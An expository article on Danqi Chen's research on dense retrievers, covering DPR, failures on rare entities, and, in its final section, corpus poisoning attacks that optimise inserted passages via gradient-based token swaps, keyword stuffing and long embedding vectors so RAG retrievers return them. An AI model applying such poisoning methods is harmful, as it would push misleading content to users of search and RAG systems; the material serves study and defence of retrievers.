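# Danqi Chen on the Robustness and Poisoning of Dense Retrievers

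## How dense retrieval works, and Danqi Chen's part in it

A retriever picks the passages most relevant to a query from a large collection, called the corpus. Search engines and programs that answer questions from documents both use retrievers. The older method, sparse retrieval, matches the words of the query with the words of the passage. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A trained model called the encoder produces these vectors, which are known as embeddings.

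Danqi Chen is an associate professor of computer science at Princeton University, where she co-leads the natural language processing group. She helped create Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues presented in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). She worked at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in the 2025–26 academic year.

Two later papers from her group are about where such retrievers fail. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, 2021) tested whether dense retrievers can find simple facts about particular people, places and works, and found that they often miss the rare ones. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, 2023) studied how safe dense retrievers are to deploy when outsiders can add text to the corpus, and found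 that a few inserted passages can mislead them on many queries. Chen and Zexuan Zhong co-wrote both papers, the first with Christopher Sciavolino and Jinhyuk Lee and the second with Ziqing Huang and Alexander Wettig. Chen's *Lab* page lists all five of her co-authors as students or visiting researchers in the group.

### BM25 and the weight of rare words

Both papers measure dense retrievers against BM25, the standard sparse method. BM25 scores a passage by adding up one contribution for each query word that the passage contains. Each contribution is the word's weight, which is high for words that few passages contain, times a factor for how often the word occurs in the passage at hand. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive the weight from a statistical model of relevance:

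weight = log( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

Here N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. Apache Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, adds 1 inside the logarithm in its *Class BM25Similarity*, so the weights of very common words stay above zero.

A retriever might search a corpus of 21 million passages to answer the question "Where was Arve Furset born?" If "Furset" occurred in 5 of the passages and "born" in 2 million (both counts are invented), Lucene's formula, using natural logarithms, would give "Furset" a weight of about 15 and "born" about 2.4.

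The second factor is tf / (tf + k), where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage and k is a constant, adjusted for passage length. This factor approaches 1 as tf grows. With k at 0.9, one occurrence gives 0.53 and five give 0.85. A single mention of "Furset" therefore adds about 8 points to a passage's score, while "born" adds less than its full weight of 2.4 however often it appears. Any passage that names Furset outranks every passage whose only match is "born". BM25 computes this ranking from word counts alone, without training or information about who Furset is.

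BM25 remains in everyday use. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization*, say that the retriever behind a coding agent is, in practice, an off-the-shelf BM25. They also argue that the logarithm in BM25's word weights flattens the difference between rare and extremely rare words too much. Replacing it with a steeper function nearly doubled a standard measure of ranking quality on a collection of Go programs, at the best setting they tried. The change did not help on three collections of ordinary text, so the classic weight seems adequate for questions in English.

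### How DPR works

BM25 cannot match different words that mean the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage with the answer describes the actor Sala Baker as "the villain Sauron", but word matching finds no link between "bad guy" and "villain". Dense retrievers are designed to match such phrases by meaning. An earlier dense retriever, ORQA, had already beaten BM25 at finding answers in a large corpus in 2019, but it needed an extra, compute-intensive round of pretraining. DPR got better results with a simpler method.

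It uses two copies of BERT, a language model already trained on general text. One copy, E_q, encodes questions, and the other, E_p, encodes passages. Each outputs a vector of 768 numbers. The similarity of question q and passage p is the inner product of their vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

To compute the dot product, one multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the products.

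The inner product also has a geometric meaning. For two vectors x and y with an angle θ between them, the law of cosines states that

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2 |x| |y| cos θ

where |x| is the length of x. Multiplying out the left side number by number gives |x|² + |y|² − 2 (x · y). The two expressions must be equal, so

x · y = |x| |y| cos θ

For a given query, |E_q(q)| is the same for every passage, so the ranking depends on the passage vector's length and its angle to the query vector. A passage vector of length 10 at 60 degrees to the query ranks above one of length 4 in the same direction as the query, since 10 × 0.5 is more than 4 × 1. If a system first rescales all vectors to length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried the cosine and found that it did worse.

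Training adjusts both encoders until questions score highly with the passages that answer them. Each training example consists of a question q, one relevant passage p⁺ and a number of irrelevant passages p⁻, the negatives. Training lowers the loss

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻)) ) ]

where the sum runs over all the negatives. The fraction in brackets works like the probability of choosing the right passage. With one negative and equal scores it is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Once the right passage leads by two points, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Researchers call this contrastive training, because the encoders learn entirely from comparisons. They come to make the distinctions that the training examples demand, and nothing in the loss guarantees any others.

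The choice of negatives therefore matters a good deal. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions, each with its relevant passage, and used the other 127 questions' passages as negatives. These in-batch negatives add almost no computation, because one matrix multiplication yields all 128 × 128 scores. For each question they then added one hard negative, a passage that BM25 ranks high but that does not contain the answer. Each question was trained against all 128 hard negatives in the batch as well as the 127 in-batch ones, for a total of 255. Adding the hard negatives raised the share of held-out questions with an answer in the top 20 passages from 73.0% to 78.0%, so part of DPR's accuracy comes from BM25.

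Each encoder reads its text alone, so the passage vectors do not depend on the question and can all be computed in advance. A network that read the question and passage together could judge relevance more precisely, but it would have to run millions of times for every question. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Computing the vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors. Indexing them with FAISS, an open-source library for searching vectors, took another 8.5 hours, compared with half an hour for a BM25 index. When a question arrives, only the question has to be encoded. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the stored vectors with the highest inner products with the question's vector, fast enough for 995 questions a second. If someone adds a passage later, the same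 encoder can compute its vector without retraining, and subsequent searches will include it.

### Top-20 retrieval accuracy

Researchers usually measure such a retriever by its top-20 retrieval accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the 20 highest-ranked passages contains the answer. A program checks this by searching the passages for the answer string. This takes little effort, but it counts any passage that contains the string, even an irrelevant one. If the answer to a question is "Norway", a passage on herring exports that mentions Norway counts as a success, though nobody could learn the answer from it. The program can also miss a passage that gives the right answer in wording that doesn't match the string.

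Chance matches most affect questions with short, common answers. Sciavolino and colleagues excluded relations with only a few possible answers, such as a person's gender, from their test set because they feared evaluation errors. When two retrievers are tested on the same questions, chance matches can help both, so a 15-point gap between them is still meaningful, but a gap of one or two points may not be.

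### Why dense retrieval looked superior in 2020

The best-known comparison uses Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries whose answers annotators marked in Wikipedia. The DPR paper reported 78.4% for DPR and 59.1% for BM25. In 2021, Sciavolino and colleagues ran the published DPR model alongside a newer implementation of BM25 and got 80.1% and 64.4%. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, matched DPR's results almost exactly with their own code but got a higher score for BM25, and concluded that the original paper had under-reported it.

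| Top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions | DPR | BM25 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpukhin and colleagues | 78.4% | 59.1% | 19.3 |
| Ma and colleagues (DPR trained on several question sets) | 79.5% | 62.9% | 16.6 |
| Sciavolino and colleagues | 80.1% | 64.4% | 15.7 |

DPR's lead shrank against a fairer baseline but stayed large. It also needed very little training data to beat BM25. On the development questions of Natural Questions, 1,000 examples were enough, and DPR kept improving up to the full 59,000. Better retrieval led to better answers. A second model, which extracts the answer from the retrieved passages, got 41.5% of the questions exactly right with DPR and 32.6% with BM25.

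DPR also seemed to work on question sets it had not been trained on. After training on Natural Questions alone, it scored 69.9% on WebQuestions and 86.3% on CuratedTREC, compared with 55.0% and 70.9% for BM25. This was a mild test of generalisation, though, because the makers of WebQuestions had collected their questions through Google's search suggestions, which probably favour subjects that many people look up.

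BM25 beat DPR by 68.8% to 63.2% on SQuAD, a set for which people wrote each question with the passage in front of them. Karpukhin and colleagues attributed this partly to the many words that question and passage shared, and partly to the narrow range of articles behind the set. They also reported that adding BM25's scores to DPR's made results on Natural Questions slightly worse. Ma and colleagues found instead that their combination did better than either method alone, reaching 82.7%. The two methods' top-20 lists had only two or three passages in common on a typical question, which suggests that each finds relevant passages the other misses.

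An appendix to the DPR paper shows one such case. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 retrieved a passage that names the actor, while DPR returned the biography of a Norwegian actor who had once played Thor Heyerdahl. Karpukhin and colleagues wrote that DPR "might lack sufficient capacity to represent salient phrases which appear rarely". They gave two examples and did not measure how often this happens.

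### RAG and the two senses of robustness

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages that a retriever supplies. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system used DPR to retrieve the passages and BART, a text-generating model, to write the answers.

How far one can trust such a system depends in part on how robust its retriever is, and Chen's two papers use "robust" in different senses. Sciavolino and colleagues mean that the retriever copes with questions whose subject or wording the training data did not cover, when nobody is trying to deceive it and the corpus is sound. Zhong and colleagues cite that problem but study another, in which a malicious user writes passages to make the retriever return them. For them, a robust retriever withstands such attacks, even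 when the questions are ordinary.

Failures on honest questions and deliberate attacks call for different tests. For honest questions, the average over a representative sample gives a reasonable estimate of how often users will meet a failure. That average doesn't show how vulnerable the retriever is to an attacker, who searches for inputs that make it fail, however rarely they would occur by chance. A remedy for one problem may also not help with the other. For example, more varied training questions might improve the embeddings of rare names but still allow a passage whose vector scores highly with thousands of unrelated queries.

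## Why dense retrievers miss rare entities

The DPR paper suggested, based on two examples, that the model may represent rare phrases poorly. Sciavolino and colleagues built a test set, EntityQuestions, to find out how serious the problem is and what causes it. Each question asks for a single fact about a named person, place, organisation or work.

### Building EntityQuestions

The questions come from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Arve Furset, place of birth, Askvoll). The team took the triples from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata facts with Wikipedia sentences, so a search of Wikipedia should be able to answer the questions. They chose 24 relations that were easy to phrase clearly and had more than 2,000 triples each in T-REx. They wrote a question template for each relation, such as "Where was [E] born?", and replaced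 [E] with the subject of a triple. The object is the answer. They randomly sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation. The overall score is the average across the 24 relations.

DPR trained on Natural Questions beat BM25 by 15.7 points on that dataset but trailed it by 22.3 points on EntityQuestions. Training DPR on four question datasets instead of one closed about a third of the gap on EntityQuestions.

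| Top-20 accuracy | DPR | DPR, four training sets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |
| Where is the headquarter of [E]? | 70.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7% | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Average of all 24 relations | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |

The gaps are especially large for questions about people. DPR trained on Natural Questions beat BM25 on only three relations: authors, the country where something is located, and the positions that athletes play. On positions, a DPR model the team retrained scored 75.7% and BM25 scored 74.3%, but on "What is [E] famous for?" the same model scored 24.4% and BM25 scored 74.7%. REALM, a dense retriever whose pretraining includes filling in blanked-out names and dates, scored 59.9% on a corpus with longer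 passages, compared with 79.5% for BM25.

DPR's vectors seem to preserve roughly what kind of name a question contains, but not the exact name. Wikipedia's article on Arve Furset, a Norwegian composer and jazz musician, opens by saying he was born in Askvoll. When asked for his birthplace, however, DPR ranked passages about three other people highest: Gard Agdi, a figure in a legendary Norse genealogy; Yrsa, a queen's daughter; and Arvid Noe, the pseudonym of a Norwegian sailor. All three have a Scandinavian connection, and "Arvid" resembles "Arve", but none of the passages mentions Furset. Similarly, when asked where the rock band Mason Proper was founded, DPR returned passages on George Mason, Freemasonry and the surname Mason.

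### Rare names or unfamiliar questions

DPR might fail on such questions because either the names or the type of question did not appear in its training data. Sciavolino and colleagues first kept the question the same and varied the name. For each relation, they ranked the subjects in Wikidata by the number of Wikipedia links to them, divided the list into eight groups with about the same total number of links, and tested up to 1,000 questions from each group. DPR did well on the most common entities, but its accuracy fell quickly as entities became rarer, while BM25's accuracy depended much less on frequency. DPR also generally did better on entities from its training questions than on randomly chosen ones. They call this pattern popularity bias. One entity with 10,000 links counts as much in this grouping as 1,000 entities with ten links each, so the groups on which DPR does badly contain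 most of the entities.

Next, they tested DPR on familiar questions about new names. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on up to 8,000 facts from one relation. No token (a word or word fragment that BERT processes as a unit) from the training facts occurred in the test facts. Accuracy on birthplaces still rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. The wording of the question did not matter much either. After training on "What is the birthplace of [E]?", DPR scored 74.7% on "Where was [E] born?"

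They then repeated the fine-tuning with one of the two encoders held fixed.

| Top-20 accuracy | Birthplaces | Headquarters | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR before fine-tuning | 25.4% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Both encoders updated | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Only the passage encoder updated | 72.8% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Only the question encoder updated | 45.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| BM25 | 75.3% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

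For questions about birthplaces and headquarters, updating the passage encoder alone gave nearly the full improvement, while updating only the question encoder gave much less. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in the passage vectors. The evidence for this is weaker for questions about creators, where updating the question encoder alone gave 19 of the 26 points of improvement.

A plot of the passage vectors suggests a reason. The team used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, the passages that answer birthplace questions lay bunched together, and afterwards they were more spread out. For a question vector q and two passage vectors p₁ and p₂, the difference in score is

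q · p₁ − q · p₂ = q · (p₁ − p₂) = |q| |p₁ − p₂| cos θ

where θ is the angle between q and p₁ − p₂. If two biographies have nearly the same vector, |p₁ − p₂| is small, and no question vector of ordinary length can produce a large difference between their scores. To put the right one first, the question encoder would have to get the direction of q almost exactly right. Moving the passage vectors apart makes this easier. Plots made with t-SNE can distort distances, so this one is weaker evidence than the encoder experiment, but the two agree.

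### Two attempted repairs

Nobody can fine-tune a retriever on every type of question, so Sciavolino and colleagues checked whether training on one relation would help with the others. Training on birthplaces raised the EntityQuestions average from 49.7% to 56.2%. About two points of the increase came from the birthplace questions, and the other 23 relations gained between four and five points on average. But accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, below BM25's 64.4%.

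Mixing birthplace questions with the original training questions kept accuracy on Natural Questions at 70.8%. However, accuracy on birthplace questions reached only 52.0%, and the EntityQuestions average fell to 47.4%, lower than before any fine-tuning. Mixing in headquarters or creator questions instead also left the average below its starting level, at 49.5% and 44.1% respectively.

The second repair keeps the passage vectors fixed and trains a separate question encoder for each relation. This avoids recomputing 21 million vectors, but it depends on passage vectors that already distinguish entities. The team compared a passage encoder trained on Natural Questions with one trained on PAQ, a collection of 65 million questions generated by a program from Wikipedia passages. The PAQ training used 70,000 questions, each about a different passage, to cover more varied facts.

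With a separate question encoder for each relation, the passage vectors based on Natural Questions averaged 61.6% and those based on PAQ 68.4%, compared with 72.0% for BM25. The PAQ model was better even without training on entity questions, at 59.3% against 45.1% for the Natural Questions model. (Both were trained in smaller batches than the published DPR, which probably explains why the Natural Questions model scored below DPR's 49.7%.) A single question encoder for all 24 relations got 65.4% with the PAQ vectors, so most of the improvement does not require a system to work out which relation a question is about. Questions about people remained hard. The PAQ version with separate encoders found the answer to 69.4% of the questions about spouses, about 20 points below BM25, although it beat BM25 by three points on questions about creators.

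### Whether the test favours word matching

BM25 was arguably bound to win on EntityQuestions, because the templates use an entity's full name, which is usually also the title of its Wikipedia article, and the corpus repeats that title in front of every passage. A user who misspelled "Furset", or asked about "that Norwegian keyboard player", would give BM25 much less to match. The 22-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the gap on ordinary queries.

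The experiments answer part of this objection. Word matching can explain why BM25 does well on rare names, but not why DPR gets worse as names become rarer when the template stays the same. After fine-tuning, a dense retriever of the same design answered nearly as many birthplace questions as BM25, so the task does not require word matching. The experiments leave open how often users ask such questions and how far DPR would trail BM25 if users named entities less exactly. The fine-tuned models were also tested only on templated questions, which differed from their training questions by a paraphrase at most.

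### Newer retrievers and added entity knowledge

By 2025, dense retrievers about the size of DPR had caught up with BM25 on average. In *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) measured 72.4% on EntityQuestions for e5-base and 71.0% for bge-base, compared with 71.2% for BM25. Both models had much larger and more varied training data than DPR, so the improvement fits the PAQ result.

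Yamada and colleagues then added a store of entity vectors to such models. Their Knowledgeable Passage Retriever (KPR) finds names in a text using a dictionary based on Wikipedia's links, which covers 7.2 million entities. To compute an entity's vector, they took up to 128 passages that link to the entity, replaced its name in each with a blank, and averaged the vectors BERT produced for the blank. The result reflects the contexts in which the entity appears.

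KPR encodes a question or passage as usual, which gives a vector h. It then adds information about the entities in the text:

z = norm( h + Σ wᵢ V eᵢ ), with wᵢ = σ( (Q h) · (K eᵢ) / √D + b )

Here eᵢ is the vector of the i-th entity, combined with information about where its name occurs. Q, K and V are matrices learned in training, D is the vector length (768), and b depends on the number of entities found. The function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and "norm" rescales the result. An entity that fits the context gets a higher weight and changes the embedding more. The entity vectors stay fixed during training, so an operator can add new entities later without retraining.

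Adding entity vectors, as KPR does, raised bge-base from 71.0% to 76.8% and a retriever built on plain BERT from 56.8% to 69.4%. The BERT version did about as well as BM25 on rare entities and clearly better on common ones. When Yamada and colleagues used random entity vectors instead, it still reached 64.9%. A random vector contains no knowledge about an entity, but it is the same in every question and passage that names the entity, so much of the benefit seems to come from a kind of exact name matching. KPR needs a good dictionary, and Yamada and colleagues did not test it in fields without a resource like Wikipedia. The entity vectors also increase the model from BERT's 110 million parameters to 5.6 billion, though they add little computation.

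An average can hide popularity bias. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split EntityQuestions by entity frequency and also tested larger models. In the table, rare entities have a frequency between 10 and 100, and common ones more than 10,000. Contriever is an older dense retriever trained without labelled questions.

| Top-20 accuracy | Rare entities | Common entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
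| BM25 | 63.5% | 69.2% | 5.7 |
| Contriever | 53.3% | 67.6% | 14.3 |
| bge-m3 | 60.3% | 75.2% | 14.9 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 61.6% | 84.3% | 22.7 |

NV-Embed-v2 is built on Mistral 7B, a language model many times the size of BERT. Velev and Spitz (2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets, not including EntityQuestions, in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, and found NV-Embed-v2 the strongest on four. On rare entities, it still did no better than BM25. It improved on Contriever by 8 points for rare entities and 17 for common ones, so the gap between rare and common entities widened.

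BM25's advantage on rare entities may depend partly on counting any passage that contains the answer string as a success. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead required the top ten passages to include the first paragraph of the entity's own Wikipedia article. NV-Embed-v2 then scored 81.9% on common entities and 67.3% on rare ones, while BM25 scored 60.8% and 41.7%, so BM25's accuracy fell more on rare entities. Zhang and colleagues advise treating these figures as a rough reference, since a script chose the paragraphs and nobody checked them.

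Zhang and colleagues also trained a dense retriever that beat BM25 on rare entities, scoring 68.1% on the usual measure. They fine-tuned Contriever on the EntityQuestions training set and 41,000 generated questions about rarer entities. They kept a generated question only if a second model could reconstruct the text from its embedding, a sign that the embedding had preserved the name. On PopQA, a similar test set, training on examples that failed this check gave worse results. Names with unusual spelling accounted for 72% of the errors they examined. Like the 2021 fine-tuning, this result shows that dense retrievers can handle rare names after training on suitable questions, but not that general training is enough.

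### Passages that contain the expected answer

A retriever may also be biased towards certain answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers, including DPR, on pairs of short artificial passages. For a question about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, one passage was "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the other replaced India with Bulgaria. Both passages have the right person and relation, so a retriever unaffected by the answer would rank each first about half the time. DPR scored the passage with the usual answer higher in 62.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest model tested, did so in 94.6%.

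The researchers also measured how likely each answer was according to the language model inside the retriever. They used only cases in which the model rated the usual answer as likelier, and the retriever's preference tended to be stronger when the gap was larger. This preference could be harmless when the expected answer is correct. In a harder test, "Mukul Roy died in India" competed with the passage about Bulgarian citizenship. The first passage does not state his citizenship, but passages like it still ranked higher in 36.6% of cases with DPR and 65.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the relation, so the averages are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. The bias also appeared with natural passages. On questions with several correct answers, all the retrievers tested tended to rank evidence for the answers their language model rated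 as likely above evidence for the others.

This might contribute to popularity bias. For a famous person, the language model may already associate the name with the right birthplace, which would raise the scores of passages that mention that place. The model is unlikely to have such an association for Arve Furset. Avigad and colleagues did not test this explanation on EntityQuestions.

### A separate limit from vector dimension

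Jinhyuk Lee, a co-author of the EntityQuestions paper, later co-wrote *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025), which presents another type of simple query that dense retrievers handle poorly. Its test set, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short texts about invented people and what they like. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "who likes X?" and has exactly two correct texts. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct texts into their top 100, while BM25 came close to a perfect score.

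The cause that Weller and colleagues set out to study is the number of different combinations that a retriever must be able to return, however common or rare the names. Suppose a corpus has n passages, and for every possible set of k passages there should be a query that ranks exactly those k first. Each of them should score at least 2γ higher than any other passage. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

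d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. The proof first shows that two queries with different result sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d balls, and C(n, k) cannot be larger than that.

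With a million passages and γ = 0.1, a dense retriever needs at least 425 dimensions to be able to return every possible set of 100 passages. For sets of 1,000, it needs at least 3,296, far more than DPR's 768.

However, the bound does not explain the poor results on LIMIT, because it requires only 10 dimensions for pairs of passages, even in a corpus of 100,000. In a version of LIMIT with 46 texts, 12 dimensions were enough when the researchers optimised the vectors directly instead of computing them from text. Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed on that version, so they must also have trouble learning suitable vectors. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) examines this gap between what vectors could retrieve in principle and what trained query encoders achieve. The theory is also incomplete, because the upper and lower bounds in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier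 for Retrieval Models?* (2026) do not match when d is small compared with k log(n/k).

Fine-tuning raised DPR's accuracy on birthplace queries by almost 50 points, but training on queries like those in LIMIT raised the share of correct texts in the top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%. BM25 largely avoids the dimension limit because it in effect uses a separate dimension for every word. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 embedding model. EntityQuestions hardly tests this weakness, since a name like Arve Furset has no synonyms.

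## How inserted passages can mislead a dense retriever

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the corpus a retriever searches, without changing the retriever itself, so that it returns them. Zhong and colleagues studied a demanding version, in which the retriever must return a few inserted passages for a broad range of queries, including ones the attacker has never seen. The attacker optimises the passages so that the retriever returns them whether or not they are relevant. Sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can add text, are natural targets.

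Corpus poisoning leaves the model and its training data unchanged, unlike data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from. Most earlier attacks on retrieval made small edits to an existing passage to change its rank for one or a few queries. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document to manipulate a language model that reads it. Those instructions act on the language model, not the retriever, but they have no effect unless the system retrieves the document, as *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out.

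### How the attack works

The attacker needs the retriever's weights, a sample of the queries users ask, and a way to add text to the corpus. Many retrievers are free to download, so the weights are often easy to get. Given sample queries q₁ to qₙ, the attacker looks for a passage a with the highest average similarity to them:

(1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a)

This average equals the inner product of E_p(a) with the mean of the query vectors. The attacker therefore looks for a text whose vector is long and points towards that mean.

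Finding such a text is difficult because words can't change by small amounts. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so testing every replacement at each of 50 positions would take 1.5 million runs of the encoder for a single change. Zhong and colleagues used a shortcut based on HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers. Each token enters the encoder as a vector e, and the gradient g describes how the average similarity responds to small changes in that vector. Replacing token t with t′ changes the similarity by roughly

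(e_t′ − e_t) · g

One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. The estimate is rough because swapping a word is not a small change, so the attack measures the actual effect of the 100 tokens with the best estimates on a batch of 64 queries. It starts from a random passage and replaces one randomly chosen token at each of 5,000 steps. The resulting passages read as gibberish but contain some words related to their target queries.

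One passage cannot be close to every query, so Zhong and colleagues used k-means clustering to group training queries with similar vectors, then optimised one passage for each group.

### Results on Natural Questions

Zhong and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the top 20 results. A query counts as misled even if the top 20 also contains a correct passage. They made the adversarial passages using a separate set of queries, and the corpus was a version of Wikipedia with 2.7 million passages.

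Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) later reran the published code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, and the last column of the table gives their results. ANCE is another dense retriever trained on labelled questions, and MS MARCO is a large set of real search queries.

| Top-20 attack success | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
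| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, several training sets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

A single passage misled Contriever on 84.2% of the queries, while 50 passages misled DPR on only 18.8%. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, all the single-vector retrievers in the test failed on at least half of the queries.

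The rerun confirmed the general pattern. The largest discrepancy was for the fine-tuned Contriever, which one passage misled on 48.4% of queries in the rerun and 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original table. DPR was less vulnerable in the rerun, at 7.0%, than in the original.

They also cut the computing time per passage from about four hours on a graphics processor, or 200 hours for 50 passages, to 15 minutes. They did this by computing with the mean query vector instead of each query separately and by processing the data in batches. Compared with the original code, the faster version did slightly worse against the two Contriever models and as well or better against the other three.

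### Other topics, a fixed message and ColBERT

According to the 2023 paper's abstract, 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions can mislead a retriever on more than 94% of questions about finance or from online forums. Zhong and colleagues tested this only on Contriever, the most vulnerable retriever in the study. They inserted the 50 passages unchanged into other corpora and got success rates of 94.1% on FiQA, a set of financial questions, and 97.2% on questions from Quora. The rates were lower for scientific papers (76.1%) and arguments (69.6%).

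Zhong and colleagues tested whether these datasets simply contain questions like those in Natural Questions by inserting, for each test query, only the passage made for the nearest cluster. The success rate fell from 94.1% to 74.0% on FiQA and from 76.1% to 28.6% on scientific papers. For many queries, the retriever had therefore returned passages optimised for quite different questions.

An attacker will usually want the passage to contain a message for readers. In a case study, Zhong and colleagues fixed the opening of each passage to a false claim that the government is poisoning people with chemtrails, and optimised only the rest. One passage misled Contriever on 11.7% of queries, and ten misled it on 59.6%. Without the fixed text, the rates were 84.2% and 98.1%. They concluded that users would see the message after two or three queries, which assumes users look through all 20 results.

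ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for every token, was harder to attack. It matches each query token with the most similar token in the passage and adds up these similarities, so changing one passage token has less effect on the total. Fifty passages of 50 tokens misled it on 11.5% of queries, and passages of 250 tokens misled it on 20.1%.

### Unknown retrievers and BM25

Adversarial passages made for one retriever rarely work on another. In the 2023 experiments, they affected fewer than 0.5% of queries when transferred between similar models, such as the two versions of Contriever, and none when transferred between models from different families. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of eight retrievers, most of them built on large language models, and the success rate stayed below 1%. They did not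 test a stronger approach, in which the attacker trains a copy of the unknown retriever and optimises passages against the copy.

The passages made for Contriever also had no effect on BM25. Zhong and colleagues then optimised 50 passages directly for BM25, one per cluster of queries, but these misled it on 0% of queries. The optimised passages repeated a single token, such as "what", 50 times. Since BM25 gives common words little weight however often they occur, a passage full of "what" cannot outrank one that names Arve Furset.

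This experiment covers only broad attacks. Someone who knows the query in advance can copy it into a document, which is called keyword stuffing. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted five documents for each query, each consisting of the query and unrelated text. At least one of the five reached BM25's top ten for all 300 queries about scientific claims and for 87.6% of 323 queries about nutrition and health. The corpora were small, with about 5,200 and 3,600 documents respectively.

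The attacker doesn't need the query's exact wording either. Sung and colleagues also tested a system that combines BM25 with an older vector method. On long scientific queries, documents containing four randomly chosen words from the query reached its top ten in 89.5% of cases, and two words were enough in 39.5%. Stuffing also worked against bge-small, a dense retriever that compares vectors by cosine. Five copies of the query always got at least one document into its top ten.

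### Why vector length matters

DPR and Contriever rank passages by inner product, so a passage with a long vector can outrank one whose vector is shorter but closer in direction to the query. Suppose the query vector has length 1. An adversarial passage whose vector has length 3 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A relevant passage whose vector has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

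Adversarial passages for Contriever exploit inner-product ranking by having unusually long embedding vectors. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues measured an average vector length of 8.51 for these passages, compared with 1.69 for genuine ones. At five times the usual length, a passage needs only a fifth of a genuine passage's cosine similarity to the query to match its score. For Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, only 8% apart. A retriever's vulnerability under inner-product ranking therefore also depends on how much an attacker can lengthen the vector by changing the text.

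Li and colleagues made these passages without any sample queries, by aiming at the average vectors of genuine passages. The inserted passages still misled both Contriever models on more than 80% of the finance and argument queries when they made up 0.01% of the corpus. They had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

The obvious defence is to limit the length. Zhong and colleagues clipped passage vectors at a maximum length α, which means multiplying each vector by

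min(length, α) / length

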